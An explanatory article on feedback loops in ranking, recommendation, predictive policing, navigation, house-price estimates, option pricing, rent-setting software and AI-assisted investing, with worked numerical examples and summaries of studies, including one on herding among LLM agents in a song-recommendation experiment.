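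When a platform ranks videos by clicks, each ranking affects the clicks used for the next one, because more people see the higher-ranked videos and people can click only on what they see. Suppose 1,000 visitors see the top video, A, and only 500 of them look as far as the second, B. If one in ten viewers clicks on each video, A gets 100 clicks and B gets 50, so A stays on top although the two are equally good. Even if 15 per cent of B's viewers click, B gets only 75 clicks, and it would need a click rate above 20 per cent, twice A's, to move up. If B had started on top with that 15 per cent click rate, it would have got 150 clicks and A only 50, so that order would have lasted too.

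The twofold advantage is hypothetical, but researchers have measured effects of position in search results. Dividing clicks by views would remove the bias here, giving 10 per cent for A and 15 per cent for B. But if no visitor scrolls down to B, its click rate can't be calculated.

### An urn that favours whatever is ahead

The simplest model of this loop is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. Each colour stands for an item, and each ball for a past click, sale or download.

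The economist Brian Arthur proposed a more general urn for competing technologies, which Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, illustrate with cars. The more people have bought electric cars, the more charging stations there are, and the more attractive an electric car is to the next buyer. If n_A earlier customers chose A and n_B chose B, the next one chooses A with probability

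p = n_Aᵏ / (n_Aᵏ + n_Bᵏ).

The exponent k sets the strength of the feedback, and k = 1 gives the original urn. If A's share after n choices is x, the next choice changes it by (p − x)/(n + 1) on average, so the share tends to rise when p exceeds x and fall when p is below x. The table gives p for an item that has 60 per cent of the choices so far, and the long-run result for two equal items. In the last column, A is intrinsically 10 per cent more attractive, so the formula multiplies n_Aᵏ by 1.1.

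| k | Chance of the next choice at a 60% share | Equal items | A more attractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | Shares even out | A gets 55% |
| 0.9 | 59% | Shares even out | A gets 72% |
| 1 | 60% | Any split can last | A's share approaches 100% |
| 2 | 69% | One item takes over | Either item can take over |

Near an even split, a one-point lead in share changes the chance of the next choice by k points, so k resembles the feedback coefficient b. When k is 1, the chance of the next choice equals the current share, as in the bank example when borrowers repaid with exactly the probability the bank announced. The final split then depends on luck. After two draws from an urn that starts with one ball of each colour, the chance of two reds is ½ × ⅔ = ⅓, and the chances of two blacks and of one of each are also ⅓. However many balls are drawn, every possible number of reds is equally likely,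 so the long-run share of red is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent.

When people favour what is already popular, early choices matter most. A Pólya urn models this process by repeatedly drawing a ball at random and returning it with another of the same colour. Each added ball tends to change the colours' shares less as the urn fills. If the urn starts with one ball of each of two colours, the final share of either colour has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. If it starts with ten of each, the standard deviation is 11 points. A platform could therefore make its rankings less arbitrary by collecting independent judgments before it displays any counts.

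When k is above 1, one item eventually gets every new choice. Oliveira (2018), in *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion*, sketches a proof that replaces the draws with random clocks:

1. Give each item a clock. When an item has n choices, its clock takes 1/nᵏ units of time to ring, on average, and each ring adds a choice.
2. If the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that A's clock rings first is exactly p. The order of the rings therefore follows the same rule as the urn.
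3. If k is 2, an item needs on average 1 + ¼ + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64 units of time, to collect infinitely many choices. Each clock therefore reaches infinity at some finite, random time.
4. One clock gets there first. The other item has only a finite number of choices at that moment, so from some point onwards the first item got all of them.

If k is 1 or less, the sum in the third step grows without limit, so both items keep getting new choices. But Oliveira explains that when k is between ½ and 1, one item still eventually takes a permanent lead, even though the two shares converge. A chart that displayed only the order would then have an arbitrary but permanent number one. If k is ½ or less, the lead keeps switching between the two items.

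The table's last column concerns quality. When k is below 1, the better item always ends up ahead, whatever the starting shares, although feedback exaggerates its advantage. When k is above 1, the worse item, B, can win. With k = 2 and many choices already made, B is likely to take over if it has more than about 52 per cent of them. Oliveira (2018) proves in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* that when the items are equal, one with a clear majority in a large urn will very probably keep it.

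The value of k is hard to determine for a real market because, as Gottfried and Grosskinsky note, the feedback rule is usually hypothetical and almost impossible to measure. A platform also influences k through its design. If it displays only the most-clicked item, that item gets every new click, which corresponds to an infinite k.

### Patrols that find crime where they go

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) used the urn to model software that decides where to send police patrols based on crime records. Each day, the system draws a ball to choose which of two areas to patrol. If the patrol discovers an incident, the system adds a ball for that area. It gets no data about the other area that day.

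If the areas have the same crime rate, this is the original urn, so the long-run split of patrols is arbitrary. One area could get 80 per cent of the patrols and 80 per cent of the recorded crime, and the records would seem to justify the patrols. If a patrol discovers an incident on 11 per cent of days in area A and 10 per cent in area B, A eventually gets nearly all the patrols, although a split in proportion to crime would give it 52 per cent.

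With rates this close, the takeover is extremely slow. Ignoring luck, B's count grows roughly as A's count to the power 10/11. B has about 530 recorded incidents when A has 1,000, and reaching that point takes nearly 40 years at one patrol a day. Over any realistic period, luck in the first few months would matter more than the difference in crime. The takeover is much faster when the difference is larger. If patrols discover incidents twice as often in A as in B, B has only about 32 when A has 1,000. It is also faster if the police send every patrol to the area with the most recorded crime, because then even a lead of one incident decides where the patrols go.

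Residents also report crimes, whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the runaway loop but don't remove it. Suppose residents report incidents at the rates a patrol would discover them, 0.11 a day in A and 0.10 in B. A's share of patrols then settles at 53.6 per cent, close to the correct 52.4. If residents report only a tenth as many, A's share settles at 63 per cent.

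The remedy is to give less weight to discoveries in heavily patrolled areas. When a patrol discovers an incident, the system records it with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. If A gets 80 per cent of the patrols, the system keeps 20 per cent of the discoveries in A and 80 per cent of those in B. On an average day it adds

- 0.8 × 0.11 × 0.2 = 0.0176 balls for A, and
- 0.2 × 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.0160 balls for B.

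The ratio is 11 to 10, the same as the ratio of the crime rates, whatever the split of patrols. A's share therefore moves towards 52.4 per cent. This is the same kind of correction as dividing clicks by views. It changes only the system's input data, so a police force could use it without access to the software's internal workings. In simulations with crime data from Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues found that the correction prevented the concentration of patrols that occurred without it.

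In the model, patrols don't change the amount of crime. If patrols do deter crime, discoveries fall where patrols go, which makes the loop less self-fulfilling. The correction also can't fix bias in what residents report or what officers choose to record. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a 2021 investigation which found that PredPol, a commercial system, disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. That finding is consistent with a runaway loop, but biased records could have produced the same pattern without one.

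### Exploration, and tastes that change

Reweighting needs some data about every option. A system can get this data by exploring, or making some of its choices at random. Suppose a platform chooses between two equal items at random for a fraction e of its visitors and uses the urn's rule for the rest. The slope of the response at an even split falls from k to (1 − e)k, and the shares even out if this is below 1. When k is 1, any amount of exploration evens out the shares in the long run, but when k is 2, more than half of all choices have to be random, which few businesses would accept.

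A little exploration is useful even when the shares stay unequal. With k = 2 and e = 10 per cent, the leading item gets about 95 per cent of the choices and the other gets about 5. That 5 per cent keeps providing data on the less popular item, so the platform can estimate its quality by dividing clicks by views.

Exploration is less effective if recommendations change what people like. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a user's interest in an item by a number that is positive if the user likes it and negative if not. Interest is weakly degenerate if it keeps reaching new extremes, and strongly degenerate if it moves ever further from its starting value and never comes back. The paper proves that weak degeneracy occurs under mild conditions if the system shows the item infinitely often. The conditions are roughly that interest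 above some threshold always has a chance of rising, and interest below it always has a chance of falling.

In one simulation, a system recommends five of 100 items to a single user, and does this 5,000 times. For an item that reinforces interest, a click raises the user's interest by up to 0.01, and a display without a click lowers it by the same amount. The chance of a click is 50 per cent when interest is 0 and 73 per cent when it is 1. When interest is above 0, a click is more likely than not, so interest tends to grow, which makes the next click more likely.

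Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders. One chose items at random, and two used standard methods for balancing exploration against clicks. The fourth had exact data on the user's current interests and recommended the five items that interested the user most. The fifth had data on which items would increase the user's interest fastest and recommended those. All except the random one soon narrowed their recommendations to about five items. The fifth changed the user's interests fastest and also got the most clicks in the long run, much as the lowest error in the biased coin example came from making the tosses more predictable.

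Adding a little noise to the recommender with perfect knowledge drove the user's interests to extremes faster, because the recommender sometimes tried items outside its usual five and found ones that increased interest more quickly. Larger amounts of noise slowed this down. Even purely random recommendations eventually pushed the user's interests to extremes, because the catalogue was fixed at 100 items and they had to be repeated.

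Adding new items to the catalogue at a steady rate worked better. It lets the platform limit how often it displays each item. When the simulated catalogue grew by five items per round, the same number that the system recommended, interests stopped drifting under the random recommender and both exploring methods. Interests kept drifting under the two recommenders with perfect information, which kept recommending old favourites.

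These results show how a recommender can speed up or slow down a change in taste, but they don't measure how often real tastes change this way. The simulation assumes that clicks reinforce interest without limit. Real users may get bored instead, and a platform can't observe their interest directly to check.

### Broader baskets and narrower markets

A recommender can make each person's purchases more varied while the market as a whole becomes more concentrated. Suppose three shoppers each buy ten units of goods. One buys nine of tea, another nine of coffee and the third nine of juice, and each also buys one of vitamins. If a recommender leads all three to buy five units of their usual drink and five of vitamins, each basket is more evenly divided, but vitamins' share of total sales rises from 10 to 50 per cent.

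Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found this combination in simulations based on Amazon purchases. They used the records of 2,191 customers across 1,561 product categories, and trained seven recommenders on the first six months. They then simulated which products customers bought over two years, keeping the real dates and basket sizes, and retrained each recommender every month.

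The adoption rate, η, is the probability that a customer chooses a product from the recommender's list of 20. Otherwise, the customer chooses from a separate set made up of 40 per cent generally popular products, 40 per cent products the customer has often bought before, and 20 per cent products new to that customer. The researchers varied η from 0, where customers never choose from the recommender's list, to 1, where they always do.

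They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products have equal sales and close to 1 when a few products have nearly all of them. As η rose from 0 to 1, the average coefficient for individual customers fell by between 11 and 35 per cent, depending on the recommender, which means that customers on average spread their purchases more evenly across products. But for most recommenders, the coefficient for the whole market rose.

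The choice of recommender mattered a lot. When everyone followed LightGCN's advice, it recommended only the 20 most popular products, and the average overlap between two customers' purchases more than doubled. NeuMF, the most accurate of the seven recommenders, left the market about as concentrated as it was without recommendations and reduced the overlap by up to a third. So greater accuracy doesn't always lead to concentration, although it sped up the drift in Jiang and colleagues' simulation of a single user.

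The individual results depend on an unusual detail of the measure, which covers only products the customer has bought at least once. It therefore measures how evenly customers spread their purchases, not how many different products they buy. A customer who buys five packets of tea and five of coffee has a coefficient of 0. One who buys six packets of tea and one each of four other products has a coefficient of 0.4 and so appears less varied, despite buying five products instead of two.

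The same team revised its interpretation in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). The new simulations used eight recommenders and added listening records from the music service Last.fm to the Amazon data. Comparing adoption rates at the end of the two years gave a similar result for individuals, with a small effect on Amazon and a large one on Last.fm. The market-wide effect was mild on Last.fm but strong on Amazon, where one recommender raised the Gini coefficient from 0.71 to 0.95.

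The team then followed each simulation month by month at a fixed adoption rate. Individual consumption became steadily less even in both datasets, whatever the adoption rate. A higher rate mostly changed how even consumption was at the start. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in individual diversity was illusory. Concentration in the whole market also grew, but more and more slowly, which suggests that it was approaching a limit.

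The word "illusory" is too strong for the Last.fm results. When η was 0, individual consumption still became less even, so recommendations can't be the only cause. The simulated customers create a popularity loop without recommendations, because most of the products they consider are ones they or others have already bought. After two years, listeners who always followed recommendations still had more even listening than those who never did. The monthly results show that recommendations don't stop consumption from narrowing, but not that they cause the narrowing.

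The second paper also found that listening can become more evenly spread across music without people exploring more. With one recommender, the most popular music on Last.fm gained plays but almost no new listeners. People had shifted their listening among music they already knew. Another recommender, which suggests items similar to those a user has already chosen, brought new listeners to less popular music.

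Both studies leave out prices and brand loyalty, and neither compares its simulated customers with real ones over the same two years. A 2018 experiment on a real shopping site, which Barlacchi and colleagues cite, gives the simulations some support. Recommendations there also made each customer's purchases more diverse and total sales less diverse.

### Do good songs recover?

Researchers can run the same market several times to find out whether a popular item is good or merely got an early lead. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this in Music Lab, an online experiment published in 2006. Visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers divided visitors among nine separate "worlds". In eight of them, visitors could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. In the ninth, they saw no counts,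 so downloads there reflected the songs' independent appeal, which corresponds to the stable signal in Hardt's model.

The counts made success more unequal and less predictable, and a song could be a hit in one world and do badly in another. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads. But later studies found that good songs tended to recover, and a 2022 reanalysis by Arnout van de Rijt found that popularity moved closer to independent appeal as downloads accumulated.

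Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the design with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. They created 48 new songs with an AI music generator, so that none could have been in the models' training data, and gave the models only the titles and lyrics. Each simulated listener, or agent, had an age, gender, country and favourite genres. It chose four titles, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

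The study covered 13 models. Each had 17 worlds containing copies of that model only:

- one independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw no counts,
- eight worlds of 720 agents, who saw how many recommendations each song had, with the titles in random order, and
- eight worlds of 720 agents, who saw the counts with the titles in order of popularity.

This makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total.

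To measure how far each world departed from independent judgment, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where pᵢ is song i's share of recommendations in a world with counts and qᵢ is its share in the independent world. D is 0 if the shares are the same. On average, it was about nine times the human figure when agents saw counts in random order and about four times when the songs were ranked by count.

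D grows faster than the songs' shares move, so these multiples don't mean that the shares moved nine or four times as far. If two songs each have half the recommendations in the independent world, a 70–30 split gives D = 0.08 and a 90–10 split gives D = 0.37. The shares have moved twice as far in the second split, but D is about four and a half times as large. The multiple was smaller for ranked lists because ranking affected people more than it affected the models.

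Outcomes also varied more between worlds. Hashemi and colleagues measured the average difference in a song's share between two worlds of the same kind. This difference was more than twice as large for models that don't reason step by step before answering as it was for people, but only slightly larger for reasoning models than for people. With ranked lists, outcomes were slightly more predictable for three of the reasoning models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, than for people.

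The researchers also compared how well a song's appeal in the independent world and its share among the first 30 agents predicted its popularity. The table gives each one's correlation with popularity, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Population | Appeal, counts only | First 30, counts only | Appeal, ranked list | First 30, ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
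| Other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

A high correlation between later choices and those of the first 30 agents doesn't by itself show herding, because copies of one model tend to like the same songs anyway. Comparing how well the early choices and the songs' appeal each predict popularity is more informative. In the ranked worlds of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, later agents reproduced the first 30 agents' choices almost perfectly, and those choices had little to do with the songs' appeal. Its worlds behaved like an urn in which any early split can last. When people saw counts without a ranking, appeal predicted popularity much better than the first 30 visitors' choices did, as expected when feedback is weak.

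To test for recovery, Hashemi and colleagues divided each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the independent ranking. Among people, the later half was closer to the independent ranking in 15 of the 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with counts only, and from 0.58 to 0.66 with ranked lists. Among the models, the later half was closer in some worlds and farther away in others, and with ranked lists the average change was close to zero.

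The lack of improvement means that weak models' early mistakes persisted, at least for as long as the experiment ran. It is less worrying for stronger models, because rankings that already follow independent appeal need little correction. With ranked lists, GPT-5's correlation with independent appeal was 0.82, well above the human 0.56, so its rankings could be better than people's even without improving.

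More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the correlation between a general capability score and divergence was −0.85 with ranked lists and −0.55 with counts only, though the second narrowly missed statistical significance. All 13 were well behind the strongest models available when the study appeared in October 2026, so if the trend continues, newer models should herd less on this task. Hashemi and colleagues warn that harder tasks, direct conversation between agents or rewards for agreeing could instead increase herding.

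Agents also herded less when each could read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four. Both divergence and unpredictability fell, though the differences between models remained. With a longer shortlist, a song needs less early popularity to be considered. Making the models' answers less random didn't reduce herding.

The comparison with people is rough because the tasks differed. People listened to music, decided how many songs to try and downloaded the ones they liked, whereas the agents read lyrics, always chose four songs and made recommendations. When counts were shown without a ranking, people saw the songs in a grid and the agents saw them in a list. The agents' tastes were also already more concentrated in the independent worlds, with a Gini coefficient of 0.45 compared with 0.19 for people.

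The comparison probably makes people look more easily influenced than they are. In a randomly ordered list, people strongly preferred songs near the top, while most of the models chose about equally from every position. Some of the human herding in ranked lists may therefore have come from reluctance to read all 48 titles, not from trust in other people's choices. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that separating the effect of being an LLM from the effects of the design would require an experiment in which people do the same task as the agents. They also leave open what happens when different models, or models and people, share the same counts.

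## Forecasts and advice that move prices and traffic

One driver who follows a navigation app has almost no effect on traffic, but thousands of drivers who get the same advice can clog the road it recommends. The severity of the congestion depends on the share of drivers who follow the advice.

Suppose 1,000 drivers make the same trip every morning and can choose between two roads, each of which takes 10 + n/50 minutes when n drivers use it. An app recommends the road that was faster the day before. Drivers who follow the app take that road, and the rest split evenly between the two.

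If 10 per cent of drivers follow the app, the recommended road gets 550 drivers and takes 21 minutes, while the other gets 450 and takes 19. The next day the app recommends the other road and the times swap. The average trip takes 20.1 minutes, barely longer than the 20 minutes it would take if drivers split evenly. If 80 per cent follow, the recommended road gets 900 drivers and takes 28 minutes, the other takes 12, and the average is 26.4 minutes.

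If a share f of drivers follow the app, the average trip takes 20 + 10f² minutes. The extra time grows with the square of f because more followers means more people on the wrong road and a longer delay for each of them. Drivers who ignore the app still average 20 minutes, since half of them use each road. At 80 per cent adoption, a follower could save eight minutes a day by choosing a road with a coin toss instead. If enough followers noticed this and stopped using the app, the swings would shrink.

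The app could also assign each driver to a road by coin toss. If everyone followed it, the roads would typically end up about 16 drivers away from an even split, which would add less than a second to the average trip. *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (2026) reports advantages for random routing in simulations where fleets of self-driving cars share two routes with human drivers.

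Making the app react less strongly also helps. Suppose it normally splits its followers evenly, and for each minute that one road was slower, it moves 5 per cent of all its followers off that road. If one road has d drivers more than its even share of 500, the travel times differ by d/25 minutes, and the next day that road has 2fd fewer drivers than 500. The feedback coefficient b is then −2f, so traffic settles if fewer than half the drivers follow the app, and the swings grow if more than half do.

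Krall (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, found a similar threshold for the age of the information. In that model, short delays are harmless, but beyond a certain delay traffic swings more and more widely between two routes until both are congested. Averaging the information over a long enough period or reducing the number of vehicles that follow the recommendations can prevent this. In the two-road example, using the average of the last two days would let traffic settle at any adoption rate below 100 per cent.

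### Navigation apps in real cities

Evidence that apps cause such swings on real roads is limited. In *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020) showed that widespread use of routing apps can make drivers switch continually between highways, but their result comes from a mathematical model, illustrated with highway sensor data. They propose limiting how quickly drivers react to congestion.

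There is better evidence that apps concentrate traffic on fewer roads. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024), Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues simulated the morning peak in three Italian cities, using GPS records to estimate where people drive. They requested routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom and raised the share of vehicles following those routes from 0 to 100 per cent. The other vehicles took imperfect versions of the fastest route, to imitate drivers relying on their own knowledge.

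| City | Fall in the number of road segments used, at full adoption | Share of CO₂ emitted on major roads, from no adoption to full adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | 18% to 36% |
| Milan | 4–7% | 10% to 26% |
| Rome | 10–14% | 26% to 34% |

Concentrating traffic on certain roads isn't always harmful. In heavy traffic, Google Maps and TomTom routes cut Milan's emissions by 19 to 22 per cent at full adoption. In Rome, the best adoption rate ranged from 20 per cent for Bing Maps to 70 per cent for TomTom's eco-routing, and at high adoption Bing Maps raised emissions by as much as 9.1 per cent compared with no adoption. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether roads have spare capacity. In Florence the services moved traffic to a moderately busy main road, but in Rome they sent more of it to roads that were already full.

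They also tested the idea on an artificial grid of identical roads. When all vehicles had the same start and destination, emissions kept falling as adoption rose, even though the vehicles used fewer roads. When a second stream of traffic crossed the first, emissions stopped falling.

The simulation covers only half of the feedback loop. The researchers requested routes for future dates, so the services relied on typical traffic and never reacted to the jams their routes caused. Cornacchia and colleagues think a full loop would probably make the concentration worse. But a live service would also send drivers around a new jam, which could spread the traffic out or cause swings like those in the two-road example.

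Apps give similar advice, so competition between them doesn't solve the problem. Routes from different services overlapped by 76 per cent on average, and using a mixture of services gave much the same results as using any one of them.

### Accurate forecasts of needless delays

An app can eliminate the swings and predict every journey time correctly while traffic is still slower than it needs to be. Suppose road A takes 10 + n/50 minutes, as before, and road B is a long detour that always takes 25. If drivers pick the faster road, traffic settles with 750 of them on A, where the trip also takes 25 minutes. The forecast of 25 minutes is stable and correct. But if only 375 drivers used A, they would take 17.5 minutes, the rest would still take 25, and the average would fall to 22.2 without making anyone's trip longer.

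But anyone on B could then save 7.5 minutes by switching to A. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that navigation services optimise each trip separately because they can't make drivers follow a citywide plan.

Google has tested a small step in that direction. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment in 10 large US cities. In each city, Google chose about 100 congested road segments and modified its Maps algorithm to favor alternatives that took about as long. For six months, it alternated between the normal and modified algorithms from day to day across the whole city. Assigning individual drivers at random would have hidden much of the effect, because drivers with normal routes would also have benefited from the emptier roads.

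The change affected fewer than 2 per cent of observed trips. Median speeds rose by about 2 per cent on the chosen segments and by 0.35 per cent across all affected roads, including those that took the extra traffic. A 30-minute trip would be about six seconds shorter if speeds rose by 0.35 per cent throughout. That saving is small for each driver, but large given how few trips changed. In the detour example, moving 20 of the 1,000 drivers from A to B does not lengthen their trips, and it shortens the trip by 24 seconds for everyone who stays on A.

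The experiment measured the effect of better advice, not of having navigation apps at all. A permanent change might achieve less, because regular drivers could discover that the congested segments had become faster and return to them. They had little chance to do this in the experiment, because the routing kept changing back.

### House prices and the Zestimate

The US property website Zillow publishes estimated values, called Zestimates, for about 104 million homes. Sellers can consult a home's Zestimate before choosing a list price, and buyers see it next to that price. Zillow then uses list and sale prices to estimate the value of similar homes.

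Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, measured each step of this loop. They tracked about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh from March 2019 to March 2021, and analysed about 38,500 that came up for sale. Anything that makes a home more valuable can raise both its Zestimate and its price, so comparing the two would not reveal the Zestimate's influence. The researchers instead used three updates to Zillow's algorithm in 2019, when many estimates jumped although the homes hadn't changed.

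A 1 per cent rise in the Zestimate raised the list price by 0.73 per cent, or by 0.58 per cent in the weeks closest to the updates. For homes with the same list price, it also raised the sale price by 0.08 per cent. That estimate excludes any effect through the list price, so it understates the total effect on sale prices. In *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, Malik and Manzoor (2023) estimated that raising a home's Zestimate by $10,000 raised its expected sale price by $1,500. Using 120,482 sales around Philadelphia, Yu (2020) also found that sale prices responded to outside shocks to the Zestimate.

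All of these effects are below 1, so an error shrinks each time it passes around the loop. Even if 73 per cent of the error remained after each round, less than a tenth would be left after eight rounds.

Fu and colleagues simulated 10,000 similar homes and raised their Zestimates by 20 per cent on average. Prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 simulated weeks. That is a short time for a housing market, but someone who bought in the first few weeks would still have overpaid. Errors in individual estimates faded more easily because Zillow averages the prices of many comparable homes, which cancels out overestimates and underestimates but not an error that all the homes share.

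The same researchers looked for lasting errors after the US declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020. Homes already on the market then sold for unusually high prices relative to their list prices in some postcodes and unusually low prices in others. The gap between these areas disappeared within a few months. It should have lasted or widened if the loop preserved such disturbances. *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values* (2024) points out that this disturbance came from outside the loop between people and the algorithm. The test is therefore less informative about an error that starts in the algorithm and affects every home it values.

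Malik and Manzoor worry more about growing trust in the algorithm than about errors in individual prices, which also fade in their model. Zillow can't observe a home's true value, so it measures the Zestimate's accuracy against sale prices, which the Zestimate has already influenced. This makes the measured error too small, so sellers trust the estimate more, and the measured error shrinks further.

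A simplified version of their argument shows how large this effect can be. Suppose sellers' valuations have a typical error of s = $15,000, the algorithm's have a typical error of $20,000, and the errors are unrelated. Sellers combine both valuations, giving the algorithm's a weight of s²/(s² + m²), where m is the typical error the algorithm reports.

1. If sellers knew the algorithm's true error, they would give it a weight of 36 per cent, and sale prices would have a typical error of only $12,000.
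2. Before anyone sees the estimates, their typical distance from sale prices is $25,000, because sellers make errors too. Sellers who use this figure give the algorithm a weight of 26 per cent.
3. Sale prices move closer to the estimates, and the reported error falls to $18,400. The weight rises to 40 per cent, then 50, then 59, and eventually approaches 100.

Every home now sells for the price the algorithm estimates, so the algorithm appears perfect. But those prices are typically off by $20,000, compared with $15,000 when sellers had no algorithm. If sellers knew more, and their own estimates were typically off by only $10,000, the weight would settle at 28 per cent and prices would be slightly more accurate than without the algorithm.

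The two studies disagree mainly about whether the Zestimate's influence stays constant. Fu and colleagues hold it fixed in their simulation, while Malik and Manzoor let it grow with the algorithm's reported confidence. The latter found that people's reliance on the Zestimate varied with how wide a range Zillow displayed around it. After Zillow updated its algorithm in June 2021, that range widened from 22.7 to 24.7 per cent even though the average error fell from 4.4 to 3.4 per cent, which suggests that the earlier range was too narrow. But they present this only as a sign that overconfidence is plausible. At their measured reliance of 15 per cent, the feedback loop would hide only about 15 per cent of the algorithm's error, so the housing market looks far from the takeover in their theory.

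### A formula that became a market convention

The Zestimate influences prices because people treat it as evidence of what a home is worth. A pricing formula can also influence a market when traders use it to decide what to buy and sell, as happened with stock options in the 1970s.

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price. The Black–Scholes formula, published in 1973, calculates what the option should cost from the share price, the strike price, the time until the option expires, the interest rate and the share's volatility, or how much its price fluctuates. MacKenzie (2003) reports that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes found only an approximate match between the formula and option prices in New York. Prices on the new Chicago options exchange initially differed from the formula even more, but by the second half of the 1970s the differences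 there were too small to matter economically.

Part of the reason was that traders had started using the formula. Black sold sheets of theoretical prices, which traders used to find options that were expensive or cheap compared with others on the same share. One option might be priced as if the share's volatility were 30 per cent, and another expiring on the same day as if it were 20. The formula allows only one volatility for the share, so a trader would sell the first and buy the second. Such trades push the two prices towards each other, which makes the market fit the formula better.

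The formula also helped make its own assumptions more realistic. It assumes that traders can borrow freely to buy shares, which US rules restricted. Regulators later let professional options traders borrow the full cost of the shares they held to offset their risks, provided they held close to the number the formula gave. The exchange's lawyer told MacKenzie that the formula also stopped people from dismissing options as gambling, which helped the market grow.

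MacKenzie rejects the alternative explanation that the formula had been right all along and traders gradually learned to price options correctly, because the fit got worse again after the 1987 stock market crash. Traders who had discovered the correct price would have had little reason to abandon it. Still, markets could have changed in 1987 in a way that made a previously correct formula wrong. Use of the formula was also only one of several causes of the earlier improvement. MacKenzie and Millo's *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003) likewise attributes the formula's success both to its use by traders and to wider changes in the market, and stresses that theories have limited power to change markets.

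### Software that sets many landlords' rents

Shared pricing software can raise prices even if no one comes to believe that an estimate is correct. Many large US landlords use programs that recommend a rent for each flat, and the best known come from the Texas company RealPage.

A landlord who raises rents by 5 per cent might lose 10 per cent of tenants if competitors keep their rents the same, but only 2 per cent if they raise theirs too. Acting alone, the landlord would end up with 1.05 × 0.90 = 94.5 per cent of the original revenue. If all the landlords follow the same program, their rents rise together, and the data show a loss of only 2 per cent. The program then predicts that a 5 per cent increase will bring in 1.05 × 0.98 = 102.9 per cent of the original revenue. It recommends the increase to everyone, and the prediction comes true. The forecast is performatively stable, but tenants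 pay more than they would if landlords competed.

Economists have looked for this effect in American rents. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heon Kim found that buildings using such software adjusted rents more quickly to market conditions, raising them in booms and lowering them in downturns. They also found signs of coordination, which they estimated added about $25 a month to the rent of each flat priced by the software. In December 2024 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers put the figure at $70. Both estimates come from economic models of how rents would have behaved under competition, which nobody can observe directly.

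The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that it pooled landlords' private data to help them avoid competing. In November 2025 the department announced a proposed settlement with no admission of wrongdoing. The software would no longer use competitors' private data when recommending a rent, and any private data used to train RealPage's models would have to be at least 12 months old. The first restriction makes it harder for landlords to raise or lower rents in step. The second mostly slows the feedback between the software's advice and the rents it learns from, because rents from a year ago may also have followed that advice.

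### Investors who ask the same model

Investors who use the same AI model may make the same mistakes even if they never see one another's trades. Suppose 100 investors each estimate a share's value with errors of the same typical size. If their errors are unrelated, they largely cancel out, and the typical error of the average estimate is one-tenth of an individual's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it is 55 per cent of an individual's, and adding more investors hardly reduces it.

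This differs from the herding in the song experiment, where agents could see earlier choices. A 2025 Federal Reserve study by Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested language models on a classic laboratory game about herding in markets. Each trader in the game gets a private clue about an asset's value and sees what others have traded. The models relied more on their private clues than people do, so they herded less, although instructions to maximise profit could make them follow the crowd when doing so was rational. But investors who ask the same chatbot the same question may all start with the same clue, unlike the traders in the game, who each get a different one.

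Trading data show that people act on AI advice. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that US share trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies with recent news. But the drop in volume doesn't show that ChatGPT's users had been trading in the same direction, which would move prices.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of similar models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated and amplify market stress. The warning describes a possible effect rather than a measured one. To test for the effect, regulators would need to know which trades followed a model's advice and how those trades would have differed without it.

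### Several forecasters, one population

Models from different companies can form a single feedback loop if they retrain on data from the same people. Suppose five apps forecast the same quantity, and the outcome falls by 0.3 for each unit that any one of them adds to its forecast. If only one app existed, b would be −0.3 and its forecasts would settle quickly. But all five fit their next forecast to the same outcome, so after one round they publish the same number. The combined coefficient is then −1.5, so the forecasts swing wider each round.

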